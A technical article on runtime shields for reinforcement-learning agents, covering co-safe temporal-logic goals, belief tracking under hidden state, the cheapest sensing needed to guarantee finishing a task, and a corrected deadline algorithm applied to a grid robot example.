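# Runtime Shields for Learned Agents: Co-Safe Temporal Goals, Hidden State and Costly Sensing

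## Shields, finite-time goals and hidden state

A runtime shield is a program that sits between a learned agent and its environment. It checks each possible action against a formal requirement, such as "never enter a danger cell", and blocks any action that would make the requirement impossible to guarantee. Shields come from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. They are now mainly used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by trial and error from numerical rewards.

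A small robot problem contains most of the difficulties. *Optimal Observation Mode Scheduling for Systems under Temporal Constraints* (Tesařová, Svoreňová and colleagues, 2016) places a robot in the top left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, with its target in the bottom left corner. In some cells an enemy detects and captures the robot. These cells follow one of three layouts, and the robot knows all three but not which is the true one. One of its sensors costs 1 per use and reports which quadrants of its surroundings contain danger. The other costs 2 and reports exactly which neighbouring cells are dangerous. Leaving both off costs nothing. The robot has to reach the target uncaptured and keep its sensing cost as low as possible.

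### Why a trained policy carries no guarantee

Training the robot with a reward for arriving and a penalty for capture does not guarantee safety, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. While it learns, the agent must try actions to discover their consequences, some of which are harmful. Afterwards it picks the action that looks best from its experience, which may still be unsafe.

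A heavier penalty helps only up to a point, because training optimises an average, which can be good even when rare disasters still happen. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, trained a controller to keep a ball bouncing for two minutes, with a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for letting the ball go dead. The learned strategy had an expected total of only about 48 hits, but it was still unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same on a grid with slippery tiles beside lava. The agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training.

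### Masking and overriding

Building a shield requires the requirement to be met and a model of the environment. The standard construction treats the environment as an opponent in a game and computes the winning region, the set of states from which some strategy meets the requirement whatever the opponent does. The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes under the model are in the winning region.

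This makes a shield act early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose inlet valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, up to two litres a second flow in, and there may be no outflow. The shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres. That level is still safe, but the tank could be full three seconds after the valve opens.

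A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A mask (also "pre-shield" or "preemptive shield") gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. An override (a "post-shield" or "post-posed shield") checks the agent's choice and replaces it with an allowed action if necessary. Masking leaves the decision with the learner but needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Overriding works with any algorithm, even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain, but it can make it unclear which action earned a reward, since the environment responds to the replacement rather than the agent's proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the rejected proposal or crediting it with the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

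Brorholt and colleagues found that masking did better than overriding in their experiments. But their comparison is partly one of timing, because the mask was active during training, while the override was added only at deployment to correct a policy trained without a shield.

A good shield is also permissive, meaning it forbids little. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that theirs blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, taking that action would leave a positive probability of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The proof depends on the model being accurate, and if the model omits a way the robot could be harmed, the shield offers no protection against it.

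The word "shield" in this sense goes back to *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which addressed hardware too complex to verify. One of its examples is a heavily optimised traffic-light controller. A small circuit attached to the controller's output can ensure that two crossing roads never both get a green light, even if proving the whole controller correct is infeasible. Two years later, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

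TempestPy, a tool that Pranger and Könighofer published in 2026, computes a shield from a model and attaches it to a standard Python training setup in a few lines of code. It works only on models that list every state explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces. It also needs a function that translates each observation into one definite state of the model. The grid robot has no such function, because it cannot tell from where it stands which of the three layouts is real.

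### Requirements that a finite run can settle

Shields take their requirements in a formal language, usually linear temporal logic. Its formulas describe infinite runs of a system, step by step, in terms of labels such as "danger" and "target" that hold or fail at each step. Three formulas are enough for the grid:

- **G ¬danger** ("always not danger") holds if no cell on the run is a danger cell.
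- **F target** ("eventually target") holds if the run visits the target at some point.
- **¬danger U target** ("not danger until target") holds if the run visits the target and no earlier cell is dangerous.

The formulas differ in whether a finite run can prove them true or false. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite run a bad prefix if every continuation of it violates the formula. A formula expresses safety if every violating run has a bad prefix. G ¬danger is a safety formula because a run that enters danger once violates it, whatever happens next. A good prefix is a finite run whose every continuation satisfies the formula, and a formula is co-safe if every satisfying run has one. F target is co safe because one visit to the target satisfies it, but no finite run can refute it because the target could still be reached later. A formula is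 co-safe exactly when its negation is a safety formula.

The robot's mission, ¬danger U target, is also co-safe. It is not a safety formula, because the robot can fail by avoiding danger forever without reaching the target, and no finite run is enough to establish that failure. The other way to fail, entering danger before reaching the target, can be detected as soon as it happens. With a deadline, both failures can be detected in finite time. "Reach the target within 14 steps, avoiding danger until then" is both co-safe and a safety requirement, because every run has a good or bad prefix of at most 14 steps.

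Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is co-safe takes some computation, and in practice people write in a fragment where the grammar ensures it. The formulas of syntactically co-safe linear temporal logic are those that the following rule generates, where *p* is any label and **X** means "at the next step":

φ ::= *p* | ¬*p* | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | **X** φ | φ **U** φ | **F** φ

The rule has no "always", and it permits negation only directly in front of a label, because "not eventually not" would otherwise mean "always". The rule can still express deadlines. For example, "target within two steps" is target ∨ **X** target ∨ **X X** target.

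For every such formula there is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many states that reads the labels of a run one step at a time and accepts exactly the good prefixes. The one for ¬danger U target has three states. It begins in "under way" and moves as follows:

| Current state | Neither label holds | Danger holds, target does not | Target holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under way | Under way | Failed | Done |
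| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The automaton never leaves "done", so entering a danger cell after reaching the target doesn't affect the result. Running the automaton alongside the robot reduces the temporal requirement to reaching "done".

Kupferman and Vardi show that the number of states in such an automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, because some good prefixes are hard to recognise. One of their examples requires that the symbol after the first "&" be another "&" or a symbol that occurred earlier. If all *n* other symbols have occurred by the time the "&" arrives, the requirement is certain to hold before the next symbol is read. To detect this, an automaton must record which symbols it has read, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of them. For missions like the robot's, the size of the automaton is seldom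 the bottleneck, because handling the hidden state usually takes far more computation.

### Tracking what the robot cannot see

Tesařová and colleagues describe the grid as a non-deterministic model, which gives the possible next states for each state and action but not their probabilities. It has 76 states, an initial one and one for each of the 25 cells in each of the three layouts. The enemy picks the layout in the initial state, and every move after that has a single outcome. They add three observation modes (no sensor, cheap sensor, better sensor), each with a cost and a function that gives the report the robot would receive in each state.

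Since different states can produce the same report, a controller has to work with the set of states the robot may be in. This set is the belief support, or belief for short. Suppose the belief is *b*, the robot takes action *a* with observation mode *m* switched on for the next state, and the report is *z*. The new belief is

*b*′ = { *s*′ : action *a* can lead from some *s* in *b* to *s*′, and mode *m* reports *z* in *s*′ }.

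The belief update moves every candidate forward and discards those that disagree with the report. At the start of the mission, the three candidates place the robot in the top left corner of layout 1, 2 or 3. With the sensors off, the belief keeps all three. With the cheap sensor on, layout 1 produces the report "south-east and south-west", because the cell directly south of the robot is dangerous in that layout and counts towards both quadrants. Layouts 2 and 3 produce an empty report. The belief therefore shrinks either to layout 1 alone or to layouts 2 and 3.

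The reading changes what a shield can permit. If the robot has not looked, the shield must block a move south, since one of the three candidates would end in danger. It can allow a move east, which is harmless in all three layouts and from which a guaranteed route to the target exists. After an empty report it can allow south as well. (In the full construction the belief also records the state of the automaton, so that each candidate carries its own progress towards "done".)

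The update doesn't use probabilities, and for some requirements they would add nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses models that assign probabilities to outcomes, so a belief there is a probability distribution over states. It relies on an earlier theorem that whether some strategy can avoid all bad states and reach the goal with probability 1 depends only on which states have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. A shield of this type therefore needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not their probabilities.

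### Sure and almost-sure guarantees, and two ways to count cost

An almost-sure guarantee, that the robot reaches the goal with probability 1, is weaker than a sure guarantee, that every possible run reaches it. Suppose that one cell on the only route is icy, and that each attempt to leave it succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A robot that keeps trying will get off the ice with probability 1. The run on which every attempt fails has probability 0 but is still possible, so the guarantee is almost-sure and not sure. A non-deterministic model has no probabilities that would justify ignoring that run, so no strategy guarantees the goal.

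The two guarantees also differ in whether they bound the time needed to reach the goal. If each action has finitely many outcomes, a strategy that surely reaches the goal does so within some fixed number of steps. An almost-sure guarantee provides no such bound, as Carr and colleagues note for their own shields.

The same distinction applies to cost. The sensing cost of a run is the sum of the costs of the observation modes used up to the first good prefix. A strategy's worst-case cost is the largest sensing cost of any run it allows, and its expected cost is the probability-weighted average over those runs. If the robot on the ice takes a sensor reading of cost 1 at each attempt, its expected cost is about 1.11 and its worst-case cost is infinite.

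The worst-case cost is therefore needlessly pessimistic for a robot on ice, but computing it requires no probabilities and can be much easier than computing the expected cost. Tesařová and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Bertrand and Genest on systems that can observe their full state at a fixed cost. For these systems, an algorithm can minimise the worst-case cost of reaching a goal with probability 1 in polynomial time, but minimising the expected cost is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case.

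### From preventing harm to finishing the task

Most shields enforce safety, but a safe robot may never reach its target. For example, a robot that moves back and forth forever between the start and the cell to its east never enters danger. Blocking every move that would make the target unreachable does not prevent this, because the target stays within reach the whole time. Carr and colleagues say that a shield cannot by itself force an agent to reach its goal. Their guarantee that the agent arrives also assumes that it tries every allowed action infinitely often in any situation it meets infinitely often.

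*Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes goals an agent must reach again and again. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) adapts the shield's requirement when the environment breaks the assumptions behind it, weakening the goals only as much as needed to keep them achievable.

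For the grid, Tesařová and colleagues computed single controllers that are certain to finish the task. Their deadlines, as given here, include the opening step, in which the enemy picks the layout. No controller can guarantee arrival within eight steps. With a deadline of nine to twelve steps, the guarantee has a worst-case sensing cost of 2, and from thirteen steps on the cost is 1. However, such a controller fixes every move, while a shield should leave the agent as much choice as it can. Can a shield guarantee that the task gets finished and still leave the agent choices, and how much sensing would it need?

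## Computing the cheapest controller that is guaranteed to finish

Before a shield can leave an agent any choice, its designer must work out the cost of finishing the task from each situation the agent may reach. Tesařová and colleagues did this for a single controller. They look for the strategy with the lowest worst-case sensing cost among those that satisfy a co-safe formula on every possible run. A variant adds a deadline. Tesařová's (2016) master's thesis, *Optimal Observation Scheduling for Systems under Temporal Constraints*, gives fuller proofs. The thesis was inspired by a planetary rover that follows a known track and saves energy by switching from its main localisation system to a less accurate one, as long as it is likely enough to stay within a safe corridor.

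### What a strategy chooses and what it pays

The method works on the grid and on any other non-deterministic model with finitely many states, actions and observation modes. Each mode *m* has a non-negative cost *g*(*m*).

A strategy maps the sequence of reports so far to a pair (*a*, *m*), where *a* is the current action and *m* is the mode that will be on in the next state. The robot therefore has to choose its sensor before it knows where the action leads. It can't take a low-cost reading and then, if that is ambiguous, take a better one in the same state. Tesařová points out that adding an action that leaves the state unchanged makes this possible, though the second reading then takes an extra step.

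Let *g*(σ) be the total cost of the modes used along a finite run σ. The worst-case cost of a strategy *C* for a formula φ is then

*V*(*C*) = max over runs ρ of *C* ( min over good prefixes σ of ρ *g*(σ) ).

No mode has a negative cost, so the inner minimum always falls on the earliest good prefix. Tesařová uses the worst case because nobody can predict with any certainty what the uncontrolled part of the world will do. The problem is to minimise *V*(*C*) over all strategies that satisfy φ on every run or, if there is a deadline *k*, over those that do so within *k* steps.

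The closest predecessor, *Minimal Disclosure in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bertrand and Genest, 2011), allows only one kind of observation, which reveals the full state at a fixed cost. Tesařová and colleagues allow any number of observation modes with different costs and replace the goal of reaching a target with an arbitrary co-safe formula. They also drop the probabilities, so their guarantee is sure rather than almost-sure.

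### A seven-state example

Tesařová and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system of seven states, *s*₁ to *s*₇. It starts in *s*₁, and the goal is to reach *s*₆ at some point. The only action in *s*₁ leads to *s*₂, *s*₃ or *s*₄, and the environment decides which. These three states look different and call for different actions:

| State | Appearance | Action *a* leads to | Action *b* leads to |
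|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₂ | Blue rectangle | *s*₅, and from there to *s*₆ | *s*₆ |
| *s*₃ | Red rectangle | *s*₆ | *s*₇ |
| *s*₄ | White diamond | *s*₇ | *s*₆ |

State *s*₇ is a dead end from which the system can't reach *s*₆. There are three observation modes. Seeing nothing costs 0, seeing the shape costs 1, and seeing both shape and colour costs 2.

A controller that observes nothing cannot be guaranteed to finish, because action *a* is fatal in *s*₄ and action *b* is fatal in *s*₃. Observing the shape is enough. The controller takes *b* if it sees a diamond and *a* if it sees a rectangle. Action *a* is right in *s*₃ and only slow in *s*₂, so this strategy reaches *s*₆ within three steps, at a cost of 1. Observing the colour as well raises the cost to 2 but lets the controller take *b* in *s*₂, so that it always arrives in two steps. The first strategy is therefore optimal without a deadline,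 and the second is optimal for *k* = 2.

After the controller has seen a rectangle and taken *a*, it may be in *s*₅, one step short of the goal, or already at the goal in *s*₆. With its sensors off, it can't tell which, and it takes *a* again in either case. From *s*₆ this leads into the dead end, which does no harm because the run has already visited the goal. A method therefore has to track which states are possible and, for each one, what the run has achieved so far.

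### From hidden states to a graph of beliefs

The method tracks progress by pairing each state *s* of the model with a state *q* of the automaton for the formula. The result is called the product. An action changes *s* as the model allows, and the automaton updates *q* according to the labels it reads. A pair is accepting if *q* is accepting.

In the printed definition, the automaton reads the labels of the state that the system is leaving, so it registers arrival at the target one step late. This delay adds no sensing cost when there is no deadline, provided that the robot can take the extra step with its sensors off. With a deadline, every bound shifts by one, and the two-step strategy in the seven-state example would count as taking three steps. The stated results are correct if the automaton instead reads the labels of the initial state and then those of each state the system enters.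 The rest of this account uses that version.

The next construction handles partial observation. Its nodes are beliefs, now sets of pairs (*s*, *q*), and its edges follow the belief update. At a belief *b*, the controller picks an action *a* and a mode *m*, and the environment picks one of the reports that *m* could produce after *a*. Each possible report leads to one successor belief. Each move has weight *g*(*m*), because only sensing has a cost. A belief is accepting if every pair in it is accepting.

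In the seven-state example, the start has three choices, one for each mode. With the sensors off, the only successor belief is {*s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄}. Seeing the shape gives two beliefs, {*s*₂, *s*₃} and {*s*₄}, and seeing both shape and colour gives three beliefs with one state each.

Requiring every candidate to be accepting does not change the worst-case cost. The cost of a single run is counted only up to its first good prefix, and a robot that can't tell it has arrived may keep using its sensors after that. But as long as the belief is not accepting, some candidate in it has not finished. The run that led to this candidate has produced the same reports with the same modes, so it has the same cost so far and will also incur the cost of the next step. So whatever cost the robot accumulates before its belief becomes accepting, some run incurs that much before reaching its own first good prefix.

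The controller's choices and the reports it receives determine the sequence of beliefs, so a strategy for the belief graph translates directly into one for the robot. At run time the controller needs only a table of choices and the belief update.

### Settling the cheapest beliefs first

The problem has now become a shortest-path problem with an opponent. The algorithm that Tesařová and colleagues use when there is no deadline combines two textbook methods, the computation of winning states and Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. It builds up a set *W* of settled beliefs, for each of which it has found the least sensing cost that guarantees the goal. Initially *W* contains the accepting beliefs, with value 0. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

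1. List every combination of an unsettled belief and a choice (*a*, *m*) for which all the successor beliefs are in *W*.
2. For each combination, add *g*(*m*) to the largest value among those successors.
3. Move the belief with the smallest sum into *W*, and record the sum as its value and (*a*, *m*) as its action.

It stops when the initial belief enters *W* or when the list in step 1 is empty. In the second case, no strategy can guarantee the goal.

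In the seven-state example, the beliefs {*s*₂}, {*s*₃} and {*s*₄} enter *W* with value 0, because from each of them one action leads straight to the goal. The belief {*s*₂, *s*₃} also gets value 0, through the belief in which the robot is either in *s*₅ or has already visited *s*₆. The belief {*s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄} never enters *W*, because both actions may lead to the dead end. This leaves the start with a sum of 1 for seeing the shape and 2 for seeing both shape and colour, and the algorithm picks the smaller sum, 1.

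A controller built this way can't loop, even where moving has zero cost. A belief is added to *W* only when all its successors under the recorded action are already there, so each step leads to a belief that was added earlier. Each belief is added only once, so the controller finishes in fewer steps than there are beliefs.

The argument behind Dijkstra's algorithm, adapted to include an opponent, shows that it is also the cheapest. Suppose the algorithm has just added belief *b* to *W* with value *v*, and consider any other strategy that guarantees the goal from *b*. Its runs begin outside the old *W* and end inside it, since the old *W* contains the accepting beliefs. Some run must therefore reach a belief *c* outside the old *W* where the strategy's choice leads into the old *W* whatever the report. Otherwise the environment could always pick a report that keeps the run outside. The algorithm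 also considered this choice at *c*, and its sum was at least *v*. The cost before reaching *c* can't be negative, so the strategy's worst-case total cost is at least *v*.

The same problem has a longer history in game theory. In *To Reach or not to Reach?*, Brihaye, Geeraerts and colleagues (2014) call it a min-cost reachability game. One player tries to minimize the total weight of the path to a target, and the other tries to maximize it. The total is infinite if the path never reaches the target. They credit Khachiyan and colleagues with extending Dijkstra's algorithm to two players when no weight is negative. *Optimal Reachability in Divergent Weighted Timed Games* (2017) notes that this extension runs in polynomial time. Negative weights make the games harder. Brihaye and colleagues show that the player trying to reach the target may then need memory to play optimally, which a table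 with one action per node can't provide.

### One action per belief is too few for a deadline

For the problem with a deadline, Tesařová and colleagues adapt the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the lowest-cost paths of at most one edge, then of at most two, and so on. Their algorithm updates all beliefs in parallel *k* times, rather than settling one belief at a time. After round *j*, the value of a belief is the least sensing cost that guarantees reaching the goal from there in at most *j* steps. These values are correct, but the algorithm stores only one action for each belief, and a controller that follows the stored actions can miss the deadline. The error appears in both the conference paper and Tesařová's thesis.

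Part of the problem is that the algorithm clears every belief's candidate action at the start of each round and fills in a new one only if the round finds a strictly lower cost. A belief that reaches its lowest cost early therefore loses its action later. This happens even in the seven-state example with *k* = 2. Round 1 stores action *b* for the belief {*s*₂}. Round 2 finds no cost below 0, so the action stays blank. The finished controller has an action for the initial belief but none for {*s*₂}, which it reaches from there. This is easy to fix by keeping the old action whenever a round finds no improvement.

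The more fundamental problem is that the right action depends on how many steps are left. Suppose the deadline is *k* = 2 and the start leads to a belief *b*₁ in one step at no cost. From *b*₁, the robot can reach the goal in one step using a mode that costs 5, or in two steps, through another belief *b*₂, with its sensors off.

Round 1 gives *b*₁ the value 5, with the costly action, and *b*₂ the value 0. Round 2 gives the start the value 0 + 5 = 5, which is correct, since only the costly action gets the robot from *b*₁ to the goal in time. But in the same round, the algorithm also finds a free two-step path from *b*₁ to the goal, and stores the free action in place of the costly one. The finished controller goes to *b*₁ and takes the free action. When the deadline expires, it is in *b*₂, one step short of the goal.

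The thesis's proof, by induction on the number of rounds, does not account for this replacement. The action chosen in round *i* leads only to beliefs from which the controller can finish within *i* − 1 steps. The proof then assumes that the controller will use the actions that made this possible, but round *i* may have replaced them with cheaper, slower ones.

The repair is to keep a separate row of the table for each number of remaining steps. For an accepting belief, *V*ⱼ(*b*) is 0 for every *j*. For every other belief, *V*₀(*b*) = ∞, and for *j* ≥ 1

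*V*ⱼ(*b*) = min over choices (*a*, *m*) of [ *g*(*m*) + max over successors *b*′ of *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b*′) ].

Each entry records the choice that attains its minimum. The controller begins in row *k* and moves down one row at each step. In the counterexample, it follows row 2 from the start to *b*₁, then follows row 1 and takes the action with cost 5. An induction on *j* now works, because the entries in row *j* − 1 don't change after row *j* is computed from them. Brihaye and colleagues describe the general technique, value iteration, in the same terms, where the *i*-th approximation gives the best values the players can achieve in at most *i* turns.

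For the seven-state example, the main entries of the table are:

| Steps left | Start | {*s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄} | {*s*₂, *s*₃} | {*s*₂}, {*s*₃} or {*s*₄} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | ∞ | 0 | 0 |

The cost from the start is 2 with two steps left because seeing only the shape could leave the controller in {*s*₂, *s*₃} with one step left, where the table entry is ∞. With three steps left, seeing only the shape is enough. More time never raises the cost, since a strategy that meets a tight deadline also meets a looser one. Once a whole row repeats the one above it, all later rows will be the same, so the calculation can stop.

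The full table needs up to *k* times as much memory as the printed algorithm but takes no more time to compute, since the printed algorithm computes the same values and discards them. Writing the deadline into the formula also gives a correct controller. "Avoid danger until the target, and reach it within *k* steps" is itself co-safe, and its automaton counts the steps. The count becomes part of each belief, so the algorithm without a deadline can handle the problem with one action per belief. The table is more convenient for a shield because it gives the cost of finishing from every belief for every number of remaining steps.

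### How the work grows

Let |*B*| be the number of beliefs and *E* the number of edges in the belief graph. With suitable data structures, the algorithm without a deadline takes time of the order of |*B*| log |*B*| + *E*, and the one with a deadline takes time of the order of *k* · *E*. Tesařová and colleagues bound *E* by |*B*| · |*A*| · *d*, where |*A*| is the number of choices and *d* is the largest number of successors that a state can have under one action. (Their printed time for the algorithm without a deadline has only |*A*| · *d* in place of *E*, apparently by oversight.)

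Both running times are modest relative to the size of the belief graph, but the graph can be enormous. A model with |*S*| states and an automaton with |*Q*| states have a product of up to |*S*| · |*Q*| pairs. Any set of these pairs could in principle be a belief, so there can be up to 2^(|*S*| · |*Q*|) beliefs. Tesařová and colleagues build only the beliefs that the robot can reach from the start. How much this shrinks the graph depends on the problem.

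Related problems with probabilities suggest that a general shortcut is unlikely. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model with hidden states in which each outcome of an action has a known probability. According to *Revealing POMDPs* (2025), deciding whether some strategy reaches a goal almost surely in a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that every algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs. Tesařová's thesis describes the worst-case problem of Bertrand and Genest as polynomial in one chapter and EXPTIME-complete in another. These descriptions can both be right if the polynomial bound is in the size of the belief graph and the exponential bound is in the size of the original model.

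Fixing the horizon makes the problem only somewhat easier. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Cano and colleagues, 2026) studies POMDPs in which an adversary picks the unknown initial state, much as the enemy picks the layout of the robot's grid. The paper notes that computing the best strategy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete for ordinary POMDPs. Such problems can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but no polynomial-time algorithm for them is known.

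### What the grid robot has to pay

The 5 × 5 grid with three possible layouts is a favourable case. The product of its 76-state model and the three-state automaton has 208 states and 667 transitions. There are therefore 2²⁰⁸ sets of product states, but the belief graph has only 375 beliefs and 2,634 transitions. It is this small because the robot always knows which cell it is in and is unsure only about the layout, and three layouts give only seven possible sets of candidates.

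Tesařová and colleagues implemented both algorithms in C++ and ran them on a laptop-class processor. Building the belief graph took 1.5 seconds, and computing the optimal strategy without a deadline took 7 seconds. That strategy has a worst-case cost of 1 and needs at most 15 steps. For deadlines below 15, each calculation took less than 3 seconds. The resulting cost is 2 for deadlines of 9 to 12 steps and 1 from 13 steps on. The conference text swaps these two costs, which can't be right because the looser deadline would then have the higher cost.

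The strategies in Tesařová's thesis show what the robot gains from the extra unit of cost. If there is time for 13 steps, the robot turns on the cheap sensor in the starting cell. If the reading reveals layout 1, the robot has a six-move route. If layouts 2 and 3 remain possible, the robot doesn't need to tell them apart, because a single 12-move route is safe in both. That route runs along the second row to the eastern edge of the grid and returns along the fourth.

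With a tighter deadline, the detour is too long. The robot then moves east and south with its sensors off, since both moves are safe in all three layouts, and turns on the better sensor as it moves east again. The sensor's report there is different in each layout, and each layout has its own five-move route to the target. The whole plan takes eight moves, or nine steps with the enemy's opening. The cheap sensor could not tell layouts 2 and 3 apart in this cell. Layout 2 has danger directly to the north and south, and layout 3 has it to the north, south-east and south-west. A cell directly north or south counts towards two quadrants, so the cheap sensor would report danger in all four quadrants in both layouts.

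The move lists in the thesis finish within the stated deadlines, so the fault in the printed algorithm seems to have done no damage here. It would not affect the costs, since the algorithm computes the values correctly. The timings are little guide to larger problems. They are also odd, because Tesařová expects the algorithm without a deadline to be faster on the problem it was designed for, yet it took more than twice as long as any run with a deadline. This is probably because it settles one belief per round, which can take hundreds of rounds on this graph, while a deadline of 14 needs only 14 rounds. If the program searched the whole graph again in each round, as the printed version does, that would outweigh the algorithm's expected advantage.

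### When finishing everything costs too much

The grid robot must complete its single task whatever the sensing cost. Tesařová's thesis also considers missions in which the controller may choose between tasks. A mission combines co-safe tasks with "or" and "then", and each task carries a reward. The aim is to minimise the worst-case sensing cost minus the rewards.

The method needs only one small change, an extra edge from each accepting belief to a new final belief, with a weight equal to minus the reward. If the candidates in a belief have earned different rewards, the weight uses the smallest. Negative weights would normally invalidate the argument behind Dijkstra's algorithm, but the argument still holds here because they occur only on the last step. This is equivalent to starting the accepting beliefs at minus their reward instead of 0.

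The thesis applies this to a rescue mission in a 6 × 6 grid, again with three possible layouts, for a total of 217 states. The enemy holds two friendly units, one of which has a guard that the robot must destroy before it can free the unit. Freeing both units brings a reward of 3, and freeing only the unguarded one brings 1. In either case the robot must then go to its base. After its first move the robot can't go anywhere safely without a sensor reading, so freeing only the unguarded unit has a sensing cost of at least 1 and a total cost of at least 0. Freeing both units takes two readings, and the cheap sensor is good enough for both, so the total cost is 2 − 3 = −1, which makes this the better choice.

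The missions cannot include instructions to repeat a task an arbitrary number of times. With such instructions there may be no optimal strategy, as the robot might always improve its total by repeating the task once more. It is also undecidable whether some strategy is sure to complete such a mission while keeping the cost below a given bound, according to a result by Tomáš Zábojník that the thesis includes. An algorithm that decided this could also decide whether an arbitrary program for a simple machine with two counters ever halts, which is impossible.

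## From one controller to a set of allowed actions

Tesařová and colleagues used their values only to extract controllers. The same values, with one row for each number of remaining steps, can also be used to build a shield. The shield lets a learned agent finish differently from the controller, for instance by taking a detour that earns more reward.

### The rule and three proofs

The shield keeps track of the current belief *b*, the number *j* of steps left and the sensing budget *r* left. Initially *j* is the full deadline *k* and *r* is the full budget *R*. The shield can start only if *V*ₖ of the initial belief is at most *R*. It then applies one rule:

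Allow action *a* with mode *m* exactly when *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b*′) ≤ *r* − *g*(*m*) for every belief *b*′ that could come next.

After each step the shield updates the belief with the new report, subtracts 1 from *j* and subtracts *g*(*m*) from *r*.

Until the robot reaches the goal, the shield always allows at least one pair. Suppose that *V*ⱼ(*b*) ≤ *r* and that *b* is not yet accepting. Then *V*ⱼ(*b*) is finite, so at least one step is left, and the table holds a pair (*a*, *m*) for which *g*(*m*) plus the largest *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b*′) equals *V*ⱼ(*b*), which is at most *r*. Subtracting *g*(*m*) from both sides gives the condition in the rule, so the shield allows this pair. The inequality *V*ⱼ(*b*) ≤ *r* holds at the start, and it holds again after every allowed pair because the rule requires it for every possible next belief.

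Every agent that obeys the shield finishes by the deadline and within the budget. If the belief has not become accepting earlier, then after *k* steps the inequality becomes *V*₀(*b*) ≤ *r*. *V*₀ is infinite for every belief that is not accepting, so *b* must be accepting. No value in the table is negative, so the remaining budget never falls below zero and the agent has spent at most *R*. This argument makes no assumption about how the agent chooses, so it also covers an untrained agent that picks at random or one that tries to fail.

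Finally, the shield blocks a pair only when allowing it would give up the guarantee of achieving the goal. If it blocks a pair, some belief *b*′ that could come next has *V*ⱼ₋₁(*b*′) > *r* − *g*(*m*). By the definition of *V*, no strategy can guarantee the goal from *b*′ with the steps and budget that would then remain. The agent might still achieve the goal after choosing such a pair, either because a harmless report arrives instead of the one that leads to *b*′ or because the environment's later behavior is not the worst case.

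The strategies that obey the shield are therefore exactly those that guarantee the goal within both limits, so the shield is maximally permissive.

The table does not depend on the budget, so one table works for every budget and every deadline up to *k*. An operator can change the budget during a run, as long as it stays at or above *V*ⱼ(*b*). Many learned agents choose only their movements and leave the sensors to other software. For such an agent, the shield can allow an action if at least one mode forms an allowed pair with it, and then switch on one of those modes itself.

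No published paper appears to build this exact shield, though several come close. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also computes a set of allowed actions for each belief support, when the task is to reach a goal while avoiding bad states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries a budget from step to step, but the budget is for the probability of violating the requirement, not for sensing cost. Sakakibara and Ushio published an online permissive supervisor for syntactically co-safe formulas in 2020.

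### Four settings of the seven-state example

In the seven-state example, the first step has only one action, so the agent chooses only what to observe on arrival in *s*₂, *s*₃ or *s*₄. The rule gives these first choices:

| Deadline | Budget | See nothing (cost 0) | See shape (cost 1) | See shape and colour (cost 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| 2 | 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
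| 3 | 2 | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 1 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The shield never allows the agent to see nothing, because {*s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄} has an infinite value in every row of the table. With a deadline of 2, seeing only the shape may be too slow. In the setting (3, 1), seeing the colour as well would exceed the sensing budget. In the setting (2, 1), the shield can't start, because *V*₂ of the start is 2.

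Only the setting (3, 2) gives the agent a choice at the first step, and more choices follow. Suppose the agent observes both shape and colour and sees a blue rectangle. It then knows it is in *s*₂, with two steps and no budget left. The shield allows action *b*, which leads straight to the goal, and also action *a*, which takes an extra step through *s*₅. If the agent observes only the shape and sees a rectangle, the shield allows only action *a*, but the agent may use its remaining unit of budget to observe the shape again. The repeat observation is useless but doesn't endanger the guarantee, so a maximally permissive shield allows it.

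### What goes wrong without a deadline

A designer might prefer to drop the deadline and use the values *V*(*b*) from the Dijkstra-style algorithm. The published version stops once it settles the initial belief, but a shielded agent may reach other beliefs, so the designer would have to run the algorithm until it can settle no more. The rule would then allow a pair if *V*(*b*′) ≤ *r* − *g*(*m*) for every belief that could come next. The agent would still always have an allowed pair and never exceed its budget, but it might never reach the goal.

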